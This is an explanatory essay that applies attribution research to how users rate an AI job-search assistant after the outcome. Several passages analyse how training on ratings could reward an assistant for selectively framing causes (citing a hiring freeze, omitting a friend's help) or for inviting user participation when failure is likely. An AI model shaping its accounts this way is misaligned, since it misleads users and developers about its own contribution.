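# How AI agents can shape whom users credit or blame for outcomes

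## How people assign credit and blame, and how it enters a rating

Attribution is a judgment about what caused an outcome, including who deserves credit or blame for it. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in exams, sports, quarrels and accidents. It matters for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, because the things they help with often turn out well or badly only later, for reasons the user can only partly see. If the developer then asks the user to rate the agent, the score depends on both the result and how the user explains it.

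For example, an assistant might plan a job search for a user who is an out-of-work bookkeeper. The assistant picks forty openings, rewrites the CV, drafts and sends the letters, and sets a timetable for interview practice. The user does the practice and sits the interviews. Two months later, when the user knows whether the search has led to an offer, the developer asks for a retrospective rating, which is a score given after the outcome is known, in this case from one to five.

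If an offer came, a user who thinks the letters led to it gives the assistant a five. Another, who thinks the interview decided it and that anyone could have written those letters, gives a three. A user who has read that local firms are short of bookkeepers may also give a three, because any plan would have worked. If no offer came, the assistant gets a one from a user who thinks it targeted the wrong firms. It gets perhaps a four if the user skipped the practice and knows it, or if half the firms stopped hiring in the meantime. These users differ in the responsibility share, which is the fraction of the outcome, from 0 to 1, that they assign to the assistant. A large share raises the rating after an offer and lowers it after a failure.

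### Where a cause lies, how long it lasts, who controls it

*An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) traces the field to Fritz Heider, who in 1958 divided the causes of an action's result into those within the person and those within the environment. Psychologists now speak of internal and external attribution. Which label applies depends on whose action is being explained, which is easy to forget when two parties worked on the same thing. If an assistant writes a poorly targeted letter for a user, the poor targeting is an internal cause for the assistant and an external one for the user.

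Weiner and his colleagues found this distinction (they call it locus) too coarse. Talent and effort both lie within a person, yet talent mostly stays put while effort comes and goes, so in 1971 they added stability. Mood and effort both come and go, but a person can decide to try harder and cannot decide to be in a good mood, and that difference gave them controllability. Weiner (2018) adds that one must specify who has the control. An unfair teacher is beyond the student's control and well within the teacher's own. Applied to a job search that produced no offer, the scheme looks like this:

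| Possible cause | Where it lies | How lasting | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows little about bookkeeping jobs | Assistant | Lasting, at least until an update | The developer |
| The assistant sent twelve letters after the deadline | Assistant | Temporary | The assistant |
| The user lacks a certificate most firms require | User | Lasting for months | The user, slowly |
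| The user skipped interview practice | User | Temporary | The user |
| Firms froze hiring this quarter | Outside both | Temporary | The firms |
| Demand for bookkeepers is shrinking for good | Outside both | Lasting | Neither user nor assistant |

The entries describe how a user might see things, and users will differ. Weiner conceded that this was true of his own early examples, since people can think of ability as something that grows, effort as a fixed trait of industrious people, and even luck as a property of lucky people. Stability is even harder to judge with software, because a user who expects a better version next month will treat the assistant's ignorance as temporary. Weiner also reviewed seven studies of how people group causes. Nearly all found locus as a dimension, and most found stability and control, though four of the seven concerned exams or other achievement.

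Each dimension goes with particular feelings. Pride needs an internal cause, so nobody is proud of an A that the teacher gave to the whole class. When people think a cause will last, they expect the same result again, and after a failure they feel hopeless. They feel angry about someone else's failure if they think the person could have controlled its cause, and sympathetic if not. Other feelings depend only on the outcome. When Weiner and his colleagues had people imagine a student's success or failure, or recall one of their own, success brought happiness and failure brought frustration or sadness, whatever the cause. These are reports of imagined and remembered feelings, not ratings of an assistant, but they suggest that an offer will raise the rating somewhat even when the user gives the assistant no credit for it.

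According to Weiner, people search hardest for a cause when a result is both bad and unexpected. A bookkeeper who expected an offer and got none is therefore among the users most likely to look for an explanation, and perhaps among those most open to the assistant's.

### From explanation to score

Airline delays offer a real case of attribution entering a rating. *The Impact of Service Operations Failures on Customer Satisfaction* compares three groups of US passengers: those whose flights ran normally, those delayed by weather, and those delayed by the airline itself. Both delayed groups were less satisfied than the first, and those delayed by the airline were the least satisfied. Passengers delayed by weather formed their overall judgment in nearly the same way as those whose flights ran normally, but when the airline caused the delay, passengers' dealings with staff counted for much less.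 This was a quasi-experiment without random assignment, so the two kinds of delay may have differed in other ways. If the pattern carries over to AI assistants, a pleasant manner will do little for an assistant's rating once the user has decided that the failure was its fault.

The cause also affects which score suffers. Weiner (2000), in *Attributional Thoughts about Consumer Behavior*, proposed that a cause's stability shapes how satisfied buyers expect to be with a product in future, while its controllability shapes whether they hold someone responsible and retaliate. Van Vaerenbergh, Orsingher and colleagues (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships Linking Service Failure Attributions to Customer Outcomes*, pooled studies of service failures and found a similar pattern. Believing that the firm could have prevented the failure produced stronger negative emotions, but directly affected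 only satisfaction with that transaction. Believing that the cause was lasting directly affected satisfaction with both the transaction and the firm as a whole. So the twelve late letters should mostly lower ratings on "how did this job search go?", while ignorance of the trade should also lower ratings on "how good is this assistant?". A developer who asks only one of these questions will miss part of what the user thinks.

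### Cause, responsibility and blame

"The assistant caused it" can mean that the assistant contributed to the outcome, was responsible for it, or is to blame for it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual distinction between these meanings before testing language models on it. Responsibility requires a causal part in the event, but it also depends on matters such as whether the agent acted freely and could have foreseen or prevented the result. Blame requires responsibility, but a good justification or excuse can remove the blame.

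Suppose one of the assistant's letters reaches a recruiter who has a grudge against the user's last employer and warns other firms not to hire the user. The letter was a cause of the warning, which wouldn't have happened without it, but hardly anyone would hold the assistant responsible, because it had no way of knowing about the grudge. If the adverts printed the twelve deadlines it missed, the assistant could have known about them, so people would be more likely to hold it responsible for missing them. If it missed them on purpose to spend the time on better-matched firms, it is responsible, but the user may accept that reason and not blame it.

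*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) turns these distinctions into a sequence of checks. A person notices that something has violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, blame depends on the agent's reasons; if not, blame depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. Most failures of a job-search assistant would be unintentional, so if the assistant writes "nobody could have foreseen the hiring freeze" and the user believes it, the user will conclude that the assistant could not have prevented the failure and will have no blame to assign.

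Malle and colleagues also hold that people are expected to justify blaming someone aloud, and they think this expectation keeps private judgments of blame closer to the evidence. People can call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but saying "he deserves blame and I can't tell you why" is socially unacceptable. A one-star score requires no justification, so a rating may be less closely tied to the evidence.

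People don't follow this sequence strictly. In *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015) review half a century of this research and conclude that seeing someone as the cause raises blame, and that wanting to blame someone makes that person look more like the cause. Even how likeable someone is in general, which has no bearing on the offence, shifts both judgments. The studies concern people judging people. If the same holds for software, a user whom the assistant has annoyed for two months will see it as more of a cause of the failure than a user who enjoyed working with it.

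Responsibility also comes in degrees, which the word "cause" tends to hide. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define these degrees formally and use an election as an example. Each voter for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one, because one switched vote would change the 6–5 result, while five others would have to switch before one more could change the 11–0 result. Likewise, a letter that won the bookkeeper's only offer is more responsible for the new job than a letter that won one of four. They define degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility given what an agent knew, so an assistant could be highly responsible for a failure but only slightly to blame.

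### When one cause weakens another

Suppose the user credits the letter for the offer, then learns that a friend had recommended them to the hiring manager. The letter now seems less important, although it hasn't changed. Psychologists call this discounting. Harold Kelley wrote in 1973 that the role of a cause is "discounted if other causes are also present" (quoted in Pirok, *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, 1983).

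A small calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the letter was good enough to win the offer by itself. Suppose also that friends put in a word one time in five regardless of the letter, that a friend's word is enough by itself, and that there is no other way to get an offer. When the offer arrives, the chance that the letter was good rises to 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.83. When the user learns that a friend put in a word, it drops back to 0.5, because the offer would have come whether or not the letter was good and so is no longer evidence about it. Experiments have found both drops back to the starting level and drops below it. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, call the first "explaining away" and the second "discounting", though many writers use the terms interchangeably.

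The same arithmetic applies to failure. The possible causes are now a bad letter and a hiring freeze that rules out any offer, instead of a good letter and a friend. Learning of the freeze lowers the user's probability that the letter was bad from 0.83 to 0.5. An assistant could therefore protect its score by mentioning the freeze after a failure and leaving out the friend after a success, without writing anything false.

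It is less certain how much real users discount. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report a review by McClure, who found that many studies had used a single scale from "person" to "situation", so that raising one cause automatically lowered the other, and that many of the effects disappeared with separate scales. A developer who asked users to split 100 points between themselves, the assistant and the market would build in the same trade-off. Most of the research also concerns whether people still believe that a cause was present. The bookkeeper knows that the letter went out and may only be deciding how much weight to give it, a judgment that researchers have studied much less.

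### What training on ratings would reward

Two proposed biases may affect how people assign credit and blame. Self-serving bias is the tendency to attribute one's successes to oneself and one's failures to outside causes. Actor-observer asymmetry is the claimed tendency to explain one's own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character or ability. How strong either bias is remains a separate question.

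Training can give an agent a similar slant even if it has no self-esteem to protect. A language model draws each piece of its text from a range of likely continuations, so its messages vary even when the situation is the same. The developer collects messages and the scores that followed them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make messages like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since users rate only some of what they see, developers often train a second model to predict the scores and use its predictions instead. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

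Suppose the assistant ends thousands of job searches with an account of who or what caused the outcome, and the wording varies. Some accounts credit the job offer to the assistant's choice of firms, and others congratulate the user. If one wording goes with scores a tenth of a point higher, training will make that wording more common, whether or not it is true. The account is self-serving if the favoured wording gives the assistant more credit for a success, or less blame for a failure, than the facts support. Training could equally favour self-blame, where the assistant takes the blame whether or not it deserves it.

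In practice, ratings sometimes depend on the wrong things. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a developers' report on improving conversational models in live use, describes models that predict whether a user will press thumbs-up. In a small study the predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, but the developers decided against training on them directly. Users tended to skip the button after an early clarifying question and press it after the final concrete answer, so the predictor came to favour long answers over questions. Users also pressed it at the end of conversations, while saying thanks and good night, and the predictor came to favour flattery. The developers used the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies. These ratings were given within a conversation, and none of the faults concerned credit or blame. But a rating given two months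 later would probably come right after the assistant's message explaining how things went.

After a success, an agent that learns from user ratings may get a lower rating if it claims the credit, because the user has a self-serving bias and wants that credit too. For example, a bookkeeper who is proud of an interview may mark down an assistant that attributes the job offer to the letters it wrote. Claiming credit may also reduce the user's gratitude. Weiner cites a 1968 study by Tesser, Gatewood and Driver in which people expected to feel most grateful for a gift meant only to benefit them, and less grateful for one that also improved the giver's reputation. We can't tell from the theory whether a proud user or a grateful one would give a higher rating. After a failure, blaming a hiring freeze suits both the user and the agent. Their interests conflict when the real cause was that the user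 skipped practice, because an honest agent then has to blame the person who rates it.

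## How strong the self-serving and actor-observer asymmetries are

How often that conflict arises depends on how much people favour themselves when they explain a result. Self-esteem is the obvious motive, since people feel better when they can take credit for a success or avoid blame for a failure. In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed the experiments and found little support for a general self-serving bias. People did seem to take extra credit for successes, but there was very little evidence that they shielded themselves from blame for failures. Miller and Ross thought that even the credit-taking might have nothing to do with self-esteem.

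### Whether the bias needs a motive

Miller and Ross suggested three ways in which someone could show the self-serving pattern while trying to be accurate. First, people mostly do things they expect to work, so they explain success by what they did and look for whatever got in the way when they fail. Second, effort and results move together when someone is improving. A bookkeeper who rehearses more before each interview and gets a little further each time can see the practice working, while one who rehearses more and gets turned down every time may fairly conclude that the cause lies elsewhere. Third, people can misjudge how much control they have, for instance by counting the times they acted and got what they wanted without asking how often they would have got it anyway.

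When two parties share the work, prior expectations alone can produce a marked asymmetry in credit and blame. Suppose a job offer depends only on the assistant writing a good letter and the user interviewing well, and both are required. The user is 80% sure that they interviewed well and 50% sure that the letter was good. If an offer comes, both must have been good. If none comes, the chance that the interview was bad is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.33, while the chance that the letter was bad is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The user therefore credits both for success but mostly blames the assistant for failure, even with no wish to look good and no error in the arithmetic. Whether this is a bias depends on whether the user had good grounds for the 80%.

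The strength of the self-serving bias depends partly on whether people expect to succeed. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, point out that people often do, because they remember good experiences better than bad ones and find it easier to imagine the one route by which a plan succeeds than the many by which it could fail. Early experiments they review suggested that men had a stronger bias than women, but some of the tasks, such as a dart game, were ones at which men expected to do well and women did not. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel, women showed the stronger bias. People who expect to fail show a weaker bias, and sometimes the reverse.

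There is also evidence that motives contribute. In one experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, people explained their test results in a more self-serving way when they had heard that the test was well validated than when they had heard that it was new and unproven. Expectations alone don't easily explain this difference, but it makes sense if people see a result on a serious test as stronger evidence of their worth. The two kinds of explanation have since come to seem compatible, because motives affect what people look for and remember. For example, a student who has just failed an exam and wonders whether she is smart tends to search her memory for exams that went well, and she may feel objective while doing it.

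People also adjust their explanations to their audience, which can reduce the bias. Participants in another experiment claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims were private than when they expected the whole group to see them, presumably because they didn't want to seem boastful. A user who sends a star rating to a software company has little reason to be modest, so I expect private ratings to show more of the bias than what users write to the assistant or tell their friends.

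### How large the bias is

*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) pooled 503 independent estimates of the self-serving bias from 266 studies. It compared how people explained good and bad events and found an average effect of d = 0.96, which means the two averages differed by 0.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. For example, if people rated how much they themselves caused an event on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, an effect of this size would make the average rating 1.2 points higher for good events than for bad ones, say 5.2 against 4.0.

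Psychologists call this a large effect, but the ratings for good and bad events still overlap a good deal. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, the curves overlap by about 63%, and about 83% of the ratings for good events are above the average rating for bad events. If one rating of each kind were picked at random, the good event's rating would be higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

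The average also combines groups that differ widely. The table's age breakdown comes from *Self-Serving Bias* (Coalson, 2014), an undergraduate thesis that reproduces more of the meta-analysis's results. The last column converts each d into a random-pick percentage, as before.

| Sample | d | How often the good event's rating is higher |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.96 | 75% |
| United States | 1.05 | 77% |
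| Other Western countries | 0.70 | 69% |
| Asian samples | 0.30 | 58% |
| Ages 8–11 | 1.27 | 82% |
| Ages 12–14 | 0.78 | 71% |
| Ages 25–55 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Over 55 | 1.38 | 84% |
| People with no psychological disorder | 1.28 | 82% |
| People with anxiety | 0.46 | 63% |
| People with depression | 0.21 | 56% |

Among people aged 25 to 55, who probably do most of the job hunting, Coalson reports 1.05 for men and 0.38 for women. No other age group showed a significant difference between the sexes.

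The self-serving bias differs between cultures, but not simply between East and West. Heine and Hamamura (2007) pooled cross-cultural studies of self-enhancement, which covers more than explanations of success and failure, and found an effect of 0.87 among Westerners, 0.52 among Asian Americans and almost none among East Asians. But *Culture moderates the self-serving bias* compared 195 students in India with 162 in Canada and found that the Indian students had the stronger self-serving bias, even though they cited more circumstances in their explanations. A developer therefore could not safely predict a country's ratings from whether its culture is individualist or collectivist.

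*Depressive realism* (2012), a meta-analysis of 75 studies with 7,305 participants, gives only weak support to the idea that depressed people see themselves accurately while everyone else is deluded. The low figure for depression has encouraged that idea. In the meta-analysis, depressed people also judged too favourably overall (d = 0.14), but less so than others (d = 0.29). In studies that checked answers against an objective standard, the realism effect was close to zero (0.03). The studies covered many kinds of judgment, so they don't establish how accurately a depressed user would explain a failed job search.

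The 0.96 also includes differences that may be accurate. It measures how differently people explain good and bad events, and people choose tasks they are good at, so their skill may really cause more of their successes than their failures. The figure also combines people's judgments of whether the cause lay in themselves, whether it would last, and whether it affected other parts of their lives. Only the first is a judgment about credit or blame. The pattern is well established, but the figure doesn't show how much credit the average user wrongly takes.

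### The same event from two sides

The self-serving bias concerns how one person explains different results, while the actor-observer asymmetry concerns how two people explain the same behaviour. Jones and Nisbett (1971) proposed the asymmetry in *The actor and the observer* and illustrated it with a student who has bad grades. The student talks about a heavy course load and trouble at home, while the adviser privately thinks the student is lazy. Jones and Nisbett thought this happened partly because the two have different information. The student remembers terms that went better, and the adviser may have seen only this one. The two also focus on different things, the student on the situation and the adviser on the student.

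If the direction of people's gaze affects how they explain behaviour, showing them the other view should change their explanations. *Videotape and the attribution process* (Storms, 1973) tested this by having pairs of students hold a short conversation while other students watched. According to McGraw Hill's *Activity 6.1 Differing Perspectives*, one camera beside a speaker filmed what that speaker saw, and another beside the observer filmed the speaker. Some participants then watched a recording from the opposite side before speakers and observers judged how far the speaker's behaviour came from personal characteristics and how far from the situation. Seeing the opposite view reversed the usual asymmetry, with speakers who saw themselves on tape giving more weight to their own characteristics and observers who saw the speaker's view giving more weight to the situation.

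Storms's experiment is elegant, and textbooks still teach it. But *Effects of Time and Perceptual Orientation on Actors' and Observers' Attributions*, a later attempt to recreate the effect, describes the study as complex and some of its results as equivocal. In the later paper's simpler experiment, students performed a motor-coordination task while others watched. Actors' and observers' attributions initially differed in the opposite direction from the one Jones and Nisbett had predicted.

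In 2006 Bertram Malle published a meta-analysis of 173 studies of the actor-observer asymmetry. The average effect was between about −0.02 and 0.10, depending on how he calculated it. Even at 0.10, the explanations of a randomly chosen actor and observer would differ in the predicted direction only about 53% of the time. When Malle corrected for journals' likely preference for positive results, the average fell to zero. A few supportive studies, including Storms's, had been cited for decades, while many studies with null or opposite results had dropped out of the discussion.

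The average is zero because two opposite patterns cancel out. For negative events, actors cited the situation more than observers did, as Jones and Nisbett had said. For positive events, actors cited themselves more than observers did. Together, these patterns look much like the self-serving bias, because people excuse their own failures and take credit for their own successes more than observers excuse or credit them. The asymmetry also appeared when people explained hypothetical events, which is a reason for caution about experiments that ask participants to imagine working with an AI.

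### Reasons and background causes

Malle thought researchers had been using the wrong categories to look for the actor-observer difference. He and Joshua Knobe argued in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior 30 Years Later* (2002) that sorting explanations into "person" and "situation" misses how people explain things done on purpose. People usually explain these actions with reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led someone to act. They can also give background causes, such as upbringing, habit or personality, which explain how the person came to have those reasons.

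Suppose the bookkeeper decided to skip interview practice. The bookkeeper would typically explain this with a reason, such as "I thought I already knew the answers", while an onlooker would typically give a background cause, such as "You always put things off". On Malle's theory, actors give relatively more reasons because they know what they were thinking when they decided, and because reasons make a decision look sensible. Observers often have to guess at the reasons, so they more often cite what they know about the person or the background.

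The older scheme handles such cases badly. "I skipped it because the questions were easy" and "I skipped it because I wanted a free evening" both give reasons the bookkeeper had in mind, but the first sounds like a situational explanation and the second like a personal one. A researcher who files them under "situation" and "person" is partly recording how the speaker phrased the reason. That may partly explain why decades of studies using those two categories produced so little.

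Malle's distinction applies to intentional acts. If the bookkeeper froze in the interview, they didn't decide to freeze and had no reasons for it, so both sides can only cite causes, such as nerves, too little sleep or a hostile interviewer.

### What to expect when a user judges a shared result

When a user and an assistant share responsibility for the result of a job search, the self-serving bias should lower the assistant's ratings whether the search succeeds or fails. Suppose the user starts from a rating of 3, adds twice the assistant's share of responsibility after a success, and subtracts twice that share after a failure. If the assistant's fair share is 0.5, it gets a 4 for a success and a 2 for a failure. If the user shifts the share by 0.1 in their own favour, it becomes 0.4 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, and the ratings fall to 3.8 and 1.8. The size of the shift is invented,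 since the meta-analysis doesn't report responsibility shares, but its direction follows from the bias.

The prediction is firmer about the user's own share than about the assistant's. A bookkeeper who doesn't blame themselves for a failed job search can still blame the assistant, the employers or bad luck. We can't tell from the meta-analysis which they will choose, or whether people treat a machine as they would a human partner. The assistant's explanation could therefore influence the choice. If it blames the hiring freeze, it is directing blame that the user was already inclined to place elsewhere, which should be easier than persuading the user to accept it.

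Depressed users may be easier to persuade that a failure was their fault, because depressed people distinguish much less between good and bad events when they explain them. If a developer trains one model on all users' ratings, depressed users might rate the model only slightly lower for blaming them, even when the blame is false. We can't infer this from the averages alone, but a developer could check by comparing how different groups of users rate the same account.

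The actor-observer research supports a narrower prediction. A user is an actor in the interview and an observer of the letters, and Malle's results give no reason to expect the user to attribute everything the assistant does to its nature. After a failure, though, the user may decide that the assistant is bad at finding jobs, when from the assistant's side the short deadlines and vague adverts would explain the result. After a success, the user may think the vacancies made the letters easy to write.

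Malle's theory also suggests that the user will be missing the assistant's reasons. If the assistant skipped a firm on purpose, the user sees only that no application went out and may explain this by a background cause, such as poor training. A note written at the time ("skipped because the advert requires a certificate you don't have") gives the user a reason they can check and then accept or reject. Such a note could make the rating fairer if it records what actually determined the choice. If the assistant writes the note after learning the result, the user can't tell whether it gives the actual reason or an excuse.

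## Customers who help produce a service and then rate it

If people favour themselves when they judge a shared result, a company that lets customers do part of the work should get less credit when things go well. Marketing researchers call this co-production, and supermarkets have used it since the 1930s by having shoppers pick and carry their own groceries. The usual argument for it is that customers' labour replaces employees' labour, which can lower prices. In *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production* (2003), Bendapudi and Leone instead studied how it affects customers' satisfaction with the firm. They kept the result the same and varied whether the customer had helped to produce it.

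### The same shelf, built by the store or by the customer

In the first study, 124 undergraduates at a large US university read six short stories about a student called Pat. Pat bought a bookshelf, a poster frame and custom-fit jeans, and used a lawyer, a travel agent and a weight-loss centre. In every story, Pat talked to an employee and settled on a product or plan. Then either the firm did the rest or Pat did part of it. For example, either the store or Pat assembled the shelf, and either the lawyer or Pat drafted and posted a letter asking the landlord to return Pat's deposit. The result turned out better than expected, as expected or worse than expected.

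Each story had six versions, and each student read one version of each story. They put themselves in Pat's place and rated satisfaction with the firm from 1 to 9. An earlier group of 49 people had rated Pat's effort on a seven-point scale, as a check that the two arrangements felt different. They rated it 5.67 when Pat took part and 2.42 when Pat didn't.

Pat's work never caused the good or bad result. Whoever assembled the shelf did it properly, but it turned out sturdier or flimsier than Pat had expected. The jeans fitted, but their colour was a pleasant or unpleasant surprise. The table shows how taking part changed satisfaction with the firm, both in this study and in a second one that gave Pat a choice.

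| Result | Study 1: no choice about taking part | Study 2: Pat chose |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Lower in all six stories | Lower in five, no significant difference in one |
| As expected | Lower in two, no significant difference in four | Lower in two, no significant difference in four |
| Worse than expected | No significant difference in any story | Higher in four, no significant difference in two |

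Bendapudi and Leone explain the top row by how customers divide credit. If Pat builds a shelf that turns out surprisingly sturdy, Pat can claim some of the credit, and so is less pleased with the store than if the store had built it and received all the credit. They predicted that taking part would not change satisfaction after a failure, such as a flimsy shelf, because self-serving customers would not accept the share of the blame that would make them less annoyed with the store. Their results showed no change in satisfaction, as predicted.

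### Whether customers refused the blame

The study found no difference, but it could have missed a small one. Only about 20 students read each version of a story, and with groups that small a standard test misses a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. If we treat the six tests as independent, all of them would miss a difference of that size only about 8% of the time, so the study is evidence against a sizeable effect. But they would all miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than a third of the time, so customers may have accepted a little of the blame.

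Blaming the store for the flimsy shelf was fair, because Pat didn't make it flimsy. The clearer error was in the successes, where Pat took credit for sturdiness that came with the product. Study 1 therefore supports only the half of the self-serving pattern in which people claim credit they haven't earned. It can't show whether customers also reject blame they deserve, because in these stories they deserved none.

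Bendapudi and Leone asked about satisfaction, not about who deserved credit or blame, so the division of credit is an inference. Resentment at having to do the work does not seem to explain the ratings by itself, because it should have lowered Pat's satisfaction whatever the result, and after failures it didn't. But if Pat resented the work and also accepted some blame, the two effects could have cancelled out after a failure.

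### Giving the customer a choice

The second study used the same stories with 135 students, but the firm now let Pat decide whether to take part. Pat weighed the money, time and effort involved, then either did the work or left it to the firm. The results for successes were much the same as in the first study. But after failures, Pat was now more satisfied with the firm when Pat had taken part, except in the stories about the poster frame and the weight-loss plan.

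Bendapudi and Leone had expected this partly because of a 1976 experiment by Arkin, Gleason and Johnston, in which people worked alone. Those who had a choice accepted responsibility for both good and bad results, while those without one accepted it only for good results. Similarly, a customer who has to assemble a shelf can blame the store's policy for any problems, but one who turned down the store's offer to assemble it knows they could have accepted, which makes it harder to put all the blame on the store.

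But the shelf would have been just as flimsy if the store had built it. Bendapudi and Leone acknowledge that in both studies, customers who took part seemed to accept more responsibility than the facts warranted. They describe choice as reducing the self-serving bias, and it did make customers treat success and failure more alike, but it didn't make them more accurate. With a choice, Pat took undeserved credit for the good shelf and undeserved blame for the bad one.

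The evidence that choice made the difference is also indirect. The stories with a choice and the stories without one belonged to separate studies, so students were not randomly assigned between them. The comparison is between a significant result in one study and a non-significant result in the other. Within the second study, the gap after failures could also have come from the customers who did nothing, because someone who chose to trust the store with the job may be especially annoyed when the shelf wobbles.

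Students in the second study also rated Pat's satisfaction with the process. Bendapudi and Leone then estimated how strongly satisfaction with the firm was related to this rating and to a bad result. In the table, numbers further from zero mean a stronger relationship, and a bad result is compared with one that was as expected.

| Story | Bad result: firm did the work | Bad result: Pat took part | Process: firm did the work | Process: Pat took part |
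|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf | −0.57 | −0.34 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Poster frame | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Jeans | −0.59 | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Deposit letter | −0.58 | −0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Hotel room | −0.63 | −0.11 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Weight loss | −0.61 | −0.63 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In five of the six stories, a bad result hurt the firm's rating less when Pat had taken part. For the hotel room, taking part made little difference. Pat's participation also made the process matter more in all six stories, though only slightly for the deposit letter and the weight-loss plan. The process findings are less secure because the students rated the process themselves, and someone who imagined Pat as generally content would have rated both the process and the firm highly. Across all participants, a result that beat expectations did not significantly raise the firm's rating in any story once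 the analysis accounted for the process. A disappointing result apparently lowered the rating more than a better-than-expected one raised it.

### When the customer's own work may be at fault

Later experiments have found customers more willing to blame themselves. *A light in the dark* (Pacheco, Becker and Brei, 2017) reports two experiments in which co-production reduced the self-serving bias after a service failed. In *Atypical Shifts Post-failure* (Sugathan, Ranjan and Mulky, 2017), 180 members of an Indian business school's alumni group imagined designing a bicycle that then had balance problems on its test rides. Some imagined choosing from many parts and fitting them to the frame with tools. Others imagined having fewer options and only showing an employee the parts they wanted. Those with the larger role blamed themselves more and the firm less.

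This is consistent with the bookshelf results, because someone who fitted the parts of a wobbly bicycle has good reason to wonder whether they did it badly, while someone who correctly assembled a flimsy shelf does not. Together, the experiments suggest that customers without a choice accept blame when their own work could plausibly have caused the failure. The experiments don't show whether these customers accept as much blame as they should, because the bicycle story doesn't establish whose fault the wobble was.

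Self-blame also went with more willingness to try again. In a second experiment, with 112 Americans, Sugathan and colleagues found that people who blamed themselves expected more success next time, and that those who expected success were more willing to take part in future. This fits Weiner's distinction between lasting and temporary causes, because effort can increase and skill can improve, so a customer who blames either for a failure can still hope to do better. In the first experiment, blaming the firm had no detectable effect on willingness to take part again. A user who returns to an assistant after a failure may therefore do so more out of confidence in themselves than in the assistant.

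Taking part can also make a failure more disappointing. In experiments on failed services, customers who were heavily involved had a wider gap between what they expected and what they got than customers who were lightly involved. So even customers who accept part of the blame may not give a higher rating.

### Why the customer thinks the firm is asking

Customers also form beliefs about why a firm wants their help. They may think it wants to offer them convenience or a better fit, or that it wants to cut its labour costs, and many think both. A study published in 2022 surveyed 12,662 customers of a multinational ready-to-assemble furniture retailer up to six times each over 32 weeks. The two beliefs were almost unrelated, so customers who thought the firm wanted to benefit them were about as likely as others to suspect cost-cutting.

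Customers who thought self-assembly was there for their benefit were more satisfied at the start (a standardised effect of 0.39). Suspecting cost-cutting had only a small effect on satisfaction (−0.04) but a larger one on willingness to pay more than competitors charge (−0.16). Over the 32 weeks, the favourable belief's effect on satisfaction faded, while the effect of suspicion did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that negative impressions last longer, but the negative effect on satisfaction was so small at the start that it had little room to fade. Yet spending records show that customers with very strong suspicions bought about 13% less over the period than those with very weak ones.

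These beliefs were not assigned experimentally, and people who already like a company probably credit it with better motives. An experiment with 931 business students gives firmer evidence about where the beliefs come from. It varied the number of assembly steps (10 or 50), the number of design options (2 or 216) and how much customers saved by doing the assembly themselves. More steps made students more suspicious of cost-cutting and less likely to see a benefit for customers. More options strengthened the belief in a benefit but did not reduce the suspicion, while larger savings strengthened that belief and reduced the suspicion.

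If the assistant asks the bookkeeper to type the same work history into thirty employers' websites, the task is like the 50-step shelf, and the bookkeeper might resent doing what seems to be the assistant's job. Choosing which firms to approach is more like the design options, and the bookkeeper might welcome it as a say in their own career. Either request could affect the rating before anyone knows whether the search has worked.

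### When the assistant shares the work

The finding most likely to carry over is that users who do some of the work give the assistant less credit for a success, even when their own part didn't contribute to it. Suppose a bookkeeper is offered a much higher salary than expected, purely because the firm pays well. Bendapudi and Leone's results suggest that a bookkeeper who sent out the application letters would be less impressed with the assistant than one who left everything to it. A developer comparing a collaborative assistant with one that worked alone could therefore see lower ratings for the collaborative one, even when the results were equally good.

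Choice could make this worse. Take the invented scale from the previous section, where a rating starts at 3 and moves up or down by twice the assistant's share of responsibility. An assistant that does everything gets a 5 for a success and a 1 for a failure. Suppose a user who takes part claims half the credit for a success, so the assistant gets a 4. If the user had no choice and refuses any blame, a failure still earns a 1. If the user chose to take part and accepts half the blame, it earns a 2. The average ratings then depend on how likely the job search is to succeed, assuming that the user's help doesn't change the odds:

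| Chance of success | Assistant does everything | User must take part | User chooses to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

On these numbers, an assistant gets better ratings by inviting the user to help whenever success is less likely than failure, and by working alone otherwise. Training on ratings could reinforce that habit even if the assistant never writes a misleading account. Bendapudi and Leone similarly advise companies to encourage participation when the product may disappoint, because the firm may get less of the blame, and to be more cautious about it when the product is likely to delight.

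Real users may not follow this pattern closely. The students read Pat's stories in minutes, had nothing at stake and gave a single rating of an imagined purchase, whereas the bookkeeper has spent two months on a job search that matters. Users also affect the result of a job search, since an interview can win or lose the offer. Bendapudi and Leone expect stronger effects in such cases, but users would then deserve some of the credit they claim. The customers in their study were also judging a firm they had paid, whereas users may separate the assistant from the company behind it.

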